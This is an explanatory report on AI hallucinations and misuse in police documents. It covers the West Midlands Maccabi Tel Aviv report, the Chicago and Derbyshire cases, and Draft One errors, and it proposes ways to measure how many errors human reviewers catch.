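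The police wrote in their report that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence for the Home Secretary. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists the match among eight inaccuracies in the report. In an interview, someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the error came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

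Later accounts have misreported the error. Thorne writes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match between Aston Villa and Maccabi, but the sentence Cooke quotes names West Ham and doesn't mention disorder.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. It could have influenced the group's later review, which left the ban in place. The chair had told the police that the information must be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

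Copilot may have been the source of other claims besides the West Ham match. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry report, refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Maccabi supporters in Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, amid serious disorder. The committee traces some of this material to a letter that a senior officer sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. If that is right, machine output could have influenced the original decision. But the committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot, and outsiders cannot check the confidential evidence. Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to the software.

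### The checks that failed

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is still investigating what individual officers and staff did. In August 2026, it set out allegations against five people, which are not findings (IOPC, 2026). The other entries in this table come from Cooke and the committee.

| Who could have caught the invented match | What they could have compared it with | What happened |
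|---|---|---|
| The staff member who researched the match | West Ham's results for that date | Allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
| The force's intelligence unit | Match records and national football police | Some of the material never went through the unit, and its lead officer for the match had no part in the report |
| The senior officer who prepared the report | The search result and match records | Included the match |
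| The most senior level of the force | The same material | Approved the report |
| The council's advisory group | West Ham's results | Did not challenge the police's evidence enough, in the committee's view |

The force had an intelligence unit that could have validated the report, but some of the material bypassed it. With the two withdrawn federal court rulings, staff similarly posted early drafts that had skipped the judges' normal review. Another reviewer would have helped in either case only if the document could not be released without that person's approval.

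The committee also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first. If so, an officer approving the report would have had no particular reason to suspect that software had invented a match. That does not excuse the approval, because human researchers can also get a date or opponent wrong.

The advisory group could not easily make up for these failures because it relied on the police as the experts on disorder. The committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive, but noted that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence".

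### Errors that the force's own sources would have exposed

Several of the other errors concern the Amsterdam match. According to the police report, Maccabi supporters had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which West Midlands Police had already assessed, confirm this. An officer who checked the claim against those reports would have found that it presented the victim's side as the attackers.

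The report also gave the number of Dutch officers on duty as 5,000. The force's own records showed about 2,000, and the Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. They recalled mentioning 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, later described the 5,000 figure to the committee as a "professional assumption".

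Nobody can establish exactly what the Dutch commanders told the West Midlands force by video on 1 October, because nobody recorded the meeting. The West Midlands officer who attended turned handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them, so an inspector cannot check the email against the original notes. An auditor has the same problem when a department deletes the first machine draft and keeps only the later version.

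Cooke attributes the exaggerations partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation. Confirmation bias can combine with automation bias, a separate problem, because an officer who already expects trouble has little reason to question a search result that seems to support the case. A rule that required officers to check only AI output might have caught the West Ham match but left the claim about 5,000 officers in the report.

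### How the errors came to light

Outsiders exposed problems in the report by going to one of its sources. On 23 November, The Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account. This gave others a reason to check the claims one by one. It did not prove every disputed claim false, because, as Cooke explains, the force had combined the Dutch briefing with information from elsewhere.

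It took longer to establish that the invented match came from AI. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, six weeks after his first answer.

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised him for "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". A record of the search, stored with the sentence it supported, could have shown on the first day where the sentence came from.

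Guildford retired in January. The IOPC said this would not end its interest in his actions. By August, it had found an indication that he, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The notices it has served do not necessarily mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate wants chief constables to set strong quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also wants national guidance under which members of advisory groups would declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output. With a declaration, the officers approving the Birmingham report would have known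 that AI had been used. The demand for verification is less helpful unless it also specifies a source to check the output against, because rereading the sentence about West Ham would not have shown that it was false.

West Midlands Police has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. If the committee's evidence is right, the Copilot search was already unauthorised. The case also contributed to the national pause on some police uses of AI in England and Wales.

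### A use-of-force report in Chicago

Police1 reports that a federal lawsuit over immigration enforcement in Chicago revealed that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT in preparing a use-of-force report. ChatGPT had not observed the incident, so any reason it added for using force would have been a guess.

Judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of federal agents in the case and found discrepancies between official accounts and video. This comparison took place in court, after the accounts were already in the official record.

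Police1 does not trace any of the discrepancies to ChatGPT. The software may have produced false details that the agent failed to notice, or the agent may have given it a false account to write up. An agent can also write an inaccurate report without any software. The case is therefore good evidence that undisclosed chatbot use can damage an agent's credibility, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the errors.

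Investigators would need the agent's instructions, the text that came back and a record of later changes to tell these explanations apart. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, warns that asking an AI system afterwards how it reached an answer cannot replace these records. The system may generate a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it produced the original text.

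The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, later vacated (cancelled) the preliminary injunction after the dispute had become moot, meaning there was no live conflict left to settle. Mootness does not imply that Ellis was wrong about the reports, but the injunction has no force, and her criticism created no binding rule on how officers may use AI.

### Two drafts that police corrected

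The clearest example of a successful source check is the Australian test of Draft One, which became public in October 2026. Fradella and White report that the officer who reviewed the footage found that a woman had said there were no threats, but the draft claimed there had been earlier threats. Like the sentence about people thrown into the river in Amsterdam, the claim reads smoothly but reverses what is in the source.

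However, the officer was working in favourable conditions. The exercise was meant to test how well the software worked, so the officer had a reason to look for faults. The incident was also in the past, so no suspect was waiting for a charging decision. An officer with three more reports to finish before the end of a shift might have trusted the same sentence. The test shows that footage can expose a plausible reversal, but not how often officers would check the footage in ordinary work.

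A reviewer could tell without checking the footage that the draft from Heber City, Utah, was wrong, because it said an officer had turned into a frog. Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026) identifies the Disney film playing in the background as *The Princess and the Frog*. The article calls the draft a police report, which could suggest that the department filed it.

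The available evidence suggests that someone caught the error about the frog while the report was still a draft. A police administrator said the department had "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", which is consistent with an error found during editing. His remark is not conclusive because he did not say when anyone noticed the error, but there is no evidence that the frog reached the official record.

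The correction is also weak evidence of careful review, because any reader would question an officer's transformation into an animal.

### An allegation of deliberate misuse in Derbyshire

Human review depends on someone wanting the document to be accurate. In Derbyshire, England, a police detective is suspended and under criminal investigation over allegations of using AI to create evidential material. Thorne reports an allegation that the detective told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review.

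These remain allegations, and nobody has brought charges. Police Professional states as fact that a British detective improperly used AI to create evidence, but the investigation has not established this. A conviction under review may still be sound, because other evidence may support it or the disputed paperwork may turn out to be accurate.

If the allegations are true, an author check could not have prevented the harm. The detective would have recognised the material as false and approved it because it served their purpose. A certification might deter some people by making punishment more likely, but someone prepared to fabricate evidence in a rape case would probably sign a false statement too.

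A supervisor or prosecutor who read only the paperwork would have little chance of noticing, since the detective could instruct the software to make the account complete and consistent. A reviewer would need to compare the paperwork with the original interviews, messages and recordings, and obtain them from a source other than the detective, who could otherwise leave out whatever contradicted the file.

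A log of the detective's instructions to the software could help show whether a false statement was deliberate. If the detective asked for a summary and the software invented a threat, the log would suggest that the detective missed the mistake, whereas a request for a threat that no witness had described would be evidence of intent. A police force can log instructions to its own software, but it may never see what an officer types into a private account on a personal phone.

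### From cases to rates

Case reports are useful for explaining how a check failed because investigators can question the people involved. Cooke's team had carried out 20 interviews and received about 200 documents when he wrote his letter, and the IOPC has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. Investigators found that the intelligence lead had no part in the Birmingham report. This may be the most useful fact for a force that wants to avoid the same mistake, and a count of false sentences would not have revealed it.

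The same cases cannot show how often reviewers miss errors. The number that becomes public depends on how many documents contain errors, how many of those errors reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones somebody later discovers and reports. Two forces can have the same number of public cases for very different reasons, as this invented example shows:

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts with a material error | 500 | 500 |
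| Errors officers catch before filing | 400 | 100 |
| False reports on file | 100 | 400 |
| Share that outsiders expose | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Public cases | 2 | 2 |

Officers in Force A catch 80% of the errors in their drafts, and officers in Force B catch 20%. Someone who counted news stories would think that the two forces reviewed their drafts equally well, because defence lawyers and journalists find a smaller share of the errors that officers miss in Force B than in Force A.

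Some errors are much easier to discover than others. According to Police Professional, a sheriff's office in Saline County admitted using AI to tidy the background of a drug-seizure photograph after people on social media questioned the image. A false arrest gives an innocent person a strong reason to challenge the evidence. Police Professional describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in custody after North Dakota police misidentified her with face recognition. A wrong word in a report on a minor theft may go unnoticed, especially if the suspect pleads guilty.

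Successful reviews are just as likely to go uncounted. An officer who deletes a false sentence before filing usually has no reason to tell anyone, and the software may not save the original. The frog case became public because it was funny. To estimate a detection rate, someone would have to examine ordinary reports as well, including those nobody has complained about.

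## How to test a review standard

A police force can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors, giving the same reports to two readers, auditing a random sample or studying edit logs. It first has to decide what counts as an error, what to compare the report with, who will score it, and what result would make it change its review standard.

### Decisions to make before the test

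Scorers can disagree about which errors are material, meaning serious enough to change a decision in the case. If a report places a threat an hour too early, one scorer may consider the error trivial while another sees that it undermines an alibi. The agency can reduce these disagreements by listing the facts that matter most, such as who struck first or whether a person agreed to a search. The list should include facts that would hurt the prosecution if misreported, as well as those that would hurt the suspect.

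A percentage of correct words cannot replace this list. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a November 2025 workshop where people from policing, government, industry and universities tried out language models on police tasks. One participant noted that errors in the wrong 5% of a transcript could make the difference between a confession and an innocent remark, while a transcript that is only 80% accurate might just lack the "ums and ahs". Word error rate, a common measure for transcripts, counts a missing "no" and a missing "um" as one error each. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend checking most closely for the errors that could do the most harm.

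Omissions are especially hard to count. *One note in three* (2026) reports 1,284 possible omissions in medical notes from three AI products. Only 6.1% of these were confirmed, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. If omissions had been confirmed at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class of confirmed errors. In an earlier audit of five products, which used a different method, omissions made up 76.3% of all errors. Whether something is missing depends on what the document should have contained, so police scorers should watch the recording and list the essential facts before they read the report.

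The scorers should compare the report with the recording, not the automatic transcript. The best source for what only the officer perceived is an account the officer gave before seeing the draft.

Mustafa and Husain (2026) offer a model for this kind of scoring in *From Weapons to Events*. They ran AI video-analysis systems on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras and checked whether the footage supported each event the systems reported. Depending on the system, 13.6% to 29.5% of the events were unsupported. They counted events with only partial or uncertain support as unsupported. An agency that adopts this strict rule should also report the uncertain events separately, because the reviewer is not at fault if the camera was pointing the wrong way.

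Scorers should not know who reviewed a report or whether software drafted it. Mustafa and Husain had two people label 100 events without knowing which system had produced them, but did not report how often the two agreed before settling their differences. An agency should keep its scorers' original answers, because frequent disagreement would mean that its definition of an error is too vague.

The choice of scorers also affects the result. Some workshop participants worried that evaluators might sabotage a tool to protect their jobs, while a department that has already paid for the software has an incentive to overrate it. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that independent researchers could set up the test while the police supply the real data. They also want prosecutors and other lawyers involved, since lawyers know which errors affect a case.

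The agency should also write down in advance what result would change its rule. For example, it might decide to require a source check on every assault report if authors find fewer than 80% of planted errors. A result of 65% would then require the change. If the agency chose the limit after seeing that result, it could pick 60% and keep its existing rule.

### Planted errors

An agency can test a review standard by planting a known number of errors in draft reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the Carnegie Mellon project that the Federation of American Scientists memo describes, experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing fabrications, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when encountered. The memo gives no detection rate, and it cautions that the officers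 had no training in editing machine drafts and were taking part in a university exercise.

In a hypothetical test, an agency plants 60 material errors in copies of old reports, one per report, and its reviewers find 39. The detection rate is 39 / 60, or 65%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 76%, and any true rate in that range would fit the result reasonably well. With 240 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would be about half as wide, running from 59% to 71%.

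The average can hide large differences between types of error, as in this invented breakdown:

| Type of planted error | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Wrong speaker or wrong order | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Deleted fact | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 60 | 39 | 65% |

This agency should worry most about omissions. However, the test included only 20 deleted facts, so the interval for that row is wide, from about 22% to 61%. The agency would need a larger test to compare the error types with any confidence.

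Real detection rates may be lower than 65%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on medical notes, collects several results for human reviewers. In one experiment with planted errors, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of both factual errors and omissions. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words, an easier task, found between 42% and 92% of them. Medical reviewers and documents differ from those in policing, but the results suggest that a police force should not assume its reviewers catch most errors.

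A detection rate can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the same agency's officers removed 130 material errors from their drafts last year. If they catch 65% of errors, the drafts contained 130 / 0.65 = 200 errors, and 70 are still on file. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 40 to 120 remaining errors.

That estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The agency can copy real mistakes from its stored first drafts. EFF suggests another realistic example, in which a person keeps saying "yeah" to show that they are listening and the software interprets it as agreement or a confession. A planted error of that type would fit the story, but a reviewer could find it by checking the recording.

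The rest of the test should also resemble normal work, so most of the reports should contain no errors. Reviewers who know that every report contains one will look harder than usual. The scorers should also count true statements that reviewers delete or change. A reviewer who deletes every sentence about a threat would remove all the false ones but also damage many accurate reports.

### Axon's absurd sentences

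Some agencies already use Axon software that plants errors in officers' real drafts. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors. The planted sentences appear when the officer inserts the draft into the report, and the software blocks the officer from submitting or copying the text until the officer removes them. In OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024), Axon's product manager Noah Spitzer-Williams lists the feature among the optional safeguards for agencies.

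The feature tests whether someone read the page, but not whether they would notice a plausible falsehood. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that this limits its effect, but says the question needs testing. Still, the feature requires few resources and may stop an officer from filing a draft completely unread.

Axon's software blocks a report until the officer removes every absurd sentence planted in the draft, so a department cannot calculate a detection rate from filed reports. They look the same whether officers noticed the sentences immediately or searched for them after an error message. The number of blocked first attempts would be more useful, but the log entries Axon describes cover requests for drafts, signatures and changes to settings, not blocked attempts. The block also needs testing, because a software fault once let reports bypass such checks.

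An agency could test whether adding absurd sentences to reports makes officers review them more carefully. It would plant a plausible error in each of a set of test reports and add an absurd sentence to a random half of them. If officers found more of the plausible errors in that half, the absurd sentences would be helping. But officers might find fewer, because once they spot the absurd sentence they may think they have finished checking.

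### Keeping test errors out of real files

A plausible planted error can do serious harm if it gets past review. A false threat in a live report could lead to a charge. Even if the agency later removed the sentence, the officer might already remember the threat as real. Spearing and colleagues found that false details in a report distort memory and that safeguards only partly protect people.

It is much safer to plant errors in copies of closed cases than in live ones, using a separate system that cannot send anything to prosecutors. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should keep a list of the planted errors, with the original wording, and account for every copy when the test ends. However, reviewers will know it is a test and may read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift.

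The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory independent of the police, avoids this problem by mixing mock cases with real ones. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, case managers act as a buffer between the people who request tests and the analysts who do them. Analysts therefore have no detective to call about a case, and mock cases can arrive like any others. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced that analysts in five sections did not know whether a case was real or a test. It noted that accredited laboratories already had to test their analysts, but that analysts everywhere else knew when they were being tested.

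*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the centre submitted 317 blind cases to its blood-alcohol analysts between September 2015 and July 2018. Of these, 89 were negative, so analysts could not assume that every test sample contained alcohol. The other 228 had one of five target concentrations, the lowest being 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for most drivers in Texas. A small error at that level could decide whether a driver is found to have broken the law. A police agency could likewise plant errors where a small change matters legally, such as whether a man made a threat before or after an officer grabbed him.

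A blind test can still be too easy. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) measured the quality of the fingerprints in Houston's blind tests to see whether it affected examiners' conclusions. Test reports need a similar check, because a good result on reports from clear recordings of calm conversations is weak evidence of how well the standard works for reports on street fights.

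A police department could put a mock report with staged footage in the normal queue for a sergeant or an outside reviewer. A coordinator would give it a reserved case number and intercept it as soon as the reviewer approved it or sent it back. The names in the report must not belong to real people, because someone might search for them in a police database. The department could tell staff that it runs blind tests, but not when.

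An agency cannot test authors this way, because officers know which calls they attended. To test the author check, it could have officers respond to a staged incident with actors and a script. The officers would know that the incident was an exercise but not that someone had altered their drafts.

### Two independent readers

An agency that does not want to plant errors can estimate the number of real errors by having two people check the same reports separately. If, for example, one reader finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are errors both readers found, they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

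The overlap between the two readers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. The first reader found 30 errors. The second found 24, including 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If the second reader found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the readers found 36 different errors, so they missed about four.

This assumes that an error one reader missed is no harder for the other to find, which is as unlikely here as with an author and a supervisor. Suppose the reports also contain 20 plausible falsehoods that neither reader would notice. One reader would still find 30 errors and the other 24, with 18 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 40. The true total would be 60, and the readers would have missed 24. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Two readers who both work from the automatic transcript have at least one, because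 neither can see that the transcript left out a "no".

Giving the two readers different material can cause the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. If one reader listens to the audio and the other watches silent video, they will find different kinds of error and have few in common. Both should have the full recording, but they could come from different professions, for example a detective and a defence lawyer.

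False alarms also inflate the estimated total. If six of the second reader's 24 errors turn out to be accurate statements, the estimate falls to 30 × 18 / 18 = 30, which would mean the first reader had found every error. A third person should therefore check each reported error against the recording before the total is calculated. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the readers had 15 errors in common instead of 18, it would rise from 40 to 48.

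### A random audit

An audit usually estimates what share of filed reports still contain a material error after review. Suppose auditors compare 300 randomly chosen reports with their recordings and find no material errors. The 95% upper limit on the department's error rate is still about 1%, because if 1% of all its reports contained a material error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. When an audit finds no errors, dividing three by the number of reports checked approximates this limit.

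For a department that files 10,000 machine-drafted reports a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 reports with a material error. The 1% limit holds only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch 65% of errors, like the reviewers in the planted-error example, the upper limit rises to about 1.5%. An agency can measure the share its auditors catch by planting errors in some of the copies it gives them.

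The sample has to be random. EFF had no list of users to choose from when it investigated Draft One in 2025, so it asked some agencies for the logs of the first users whose names came up under M, J and S. That was a sensible way to get some records, but records chosen that way cannot support an estimate for a whole department. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users, which should make it easier to draw a random sample.

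A good overall result may not apply to the hardest cases. In Mustafa and Husain's tests, every system did worse on long recordings and on those dominated by shouting or crowd noise. If only 60 of the 300 audited reports came from noisy scenes, finding no errors in those 60 would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 5% for such reports. The department could sample them more heavily and then adjust the overall error rate to correct for the extra sampling.

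Auditing also takes time. Mustafa and Husain cite a London trial in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings lasting 12,212 hours, an average of about 15 minutes each. If each report were based on one recording of that length, auditors would need about 76 hours to watch the footage for 300 reports once, not counting time to replay any of it or write up their findings.

Software could do some of this work. Mustafa and Husain used an AI model to judge whether the footage supported each event, and it agreed with the human labels on 96 of 100 events. But it accepted one of the 25 events (4%) that people had judged unsupported. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, so the model might accept almost one in five unsupported events.

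Automated checks are even weaker at noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best set-ups found only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions. A department that relied on software for its audit could pass a report that left out a woman's bruise.

### Edit logs and reading time

Edit records are easier to collect than any of these measures because officers produce them as they work. An agency that keeps first drafts can compare them with the filed reports, but it cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the officer or a sergeant made a change.

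The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well someone checked a draft. These two hypothetical officers have each filed 20 reports:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of words changed | 2% | 2% |
| Typical time from draft to signature | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Material errors in the first drafts | 0 | 8 |
| Material errors in the filed reports | 0 | 7 |

Officer A received good drafts and had little to correct, while Officer B missed seven of eight errors. Their editing records look identical, so an auditor needs the recordings to tell them apart.

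Requiring a minimum amount of editing does not ensure that officers correct errors. If an agency requires changes to 10% of the words, an officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40. Deleting a false sentence about threats might account for six of them. Moved words count too, so moving a 40-word paragraph would meet the requirement without correcting anything. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make unnecessary changes, each of which could introduce an error.

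Short reading times are more useful to an auditor than long ones. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word draft takes two and a half minutes to read, so an officer who signed it after 30 seconds cannot have read it all. A long delay before signing is harder to interpret, because the officer may have been checking the footage or answering another call. EFF found that user logs also record when somebody accesses a piece of evidence. That could help an auditor find officers who never opened the recording, but an officer can open a recording without watching it.

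Ogbonna and colleagues also warn against treating speed as a sign of success. An agency can check whether officers who sign quickly miss more errors by comparing its logs of reading time with the results of planted-error tests. If they do, reading time is a useful warning sign in that department. Officers should not have to meet a reading-time target, though, because they could do so by leaving the page open without reading it.

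### A trial of three kinds of review

None of these methods shows whether a second check is worth adding. That requires a trial that randomly assigns each report to a type of review. The design and results below are hypothetical.

Several departments recruit 240 officers, since the patrol force in a city like Manchester, New Hampshire, would be too small. Each officer wears a camera and responds to one staged incident. The actors follow a script, so the researchers know what happened even where the recording is unclear. The script includes details nobody mentions, such as a bruise. Drafting software writes a report, and the researchers introduce three material errors: an invented detail, a statement credited to the wrong person and a missing fact.

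Before the officers see their drafts, the researchers randomly assign them to three groups of 80:

- In the author-check group, the officer corrects and signs the draft, with the recording available.
- In the supervisor group, the officer does the same, and then a sergeant reads the report without the recording and approves it or sends it back.
- In the source-check group, the officer does the same, and then a reviewer from outside the department compares the report with the recording without seeing the officer's signature.

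Officers have to know which check their reports will get, as they would in real work, so that the trial can detect whether they take less care when they expect a second reader. Comparing all three checks on the same finished reports would take less work but would miss this effect. Reviewers should also get some reports without planted errors, so that they do not expect to find three in each.

The main outcome is the share of planted errors left in the final report. Scorers who do not know which group a report came from also count the software's own errors, any true statements that reviewers removed, and the staff time for each report. Possible results might look like this:

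| | Author check | Author and supervisor | Author and independent source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Errors left | 84 (35%) | 72 (30%) | 36 (15%) |
| True statements removed | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Staff time per report | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |

With the supervisor, the share of errors that remain is 5 percentage points lower than with the author check alone, but the 95% interval runs from 13 points lower to 3 points higher, so the sergeants may have made no difference. With the source check, the share is 20 points lower, with an interval of about 12 to 28. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the three errors in a report as independent tests, even though the same people reviewed all three.

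Suppose the departments had agreed to adopt a second check only if it reduced the share of errors remaining by at least 10 points, even at the smallest reduction in the interval. The source check would narrowly pass and the supervisor's check would fail. The departments should also limit how many true statements a check can remove, because deleting accurate evidence can damage a case too.

The review times need adjusting before anyone applies them to real work. In the trial, the source check takes 35 extra minutes per report and removes 48 more errors across 80 reports, or one error for every 58 minutes of work. But each trial draft contains three planted errors. If only one real draft in five contains a material error, removing one would take about 15 hours. The same calculation gives about eight hours for the supervisor's check, though the trial would not have shown that this check removes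 any errors.

If the source check did best, the trial would not show whether this was because the reviewer had the recording or came from outside. A fourth group, in which the officer's own sergeant watches the recording, would help separate these explanations. It would require another 80 officers, but a department would want the answer because its own sergeants are easier to schedule than outsiders.

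The trial would also measure officers when they are most careful, because they know that the incident is an exercise. The departments could test whether attention fades with use by comparing the detection rates of new and long-standing users of the software, then repeating the trial a year later with the same officers and new scripts.
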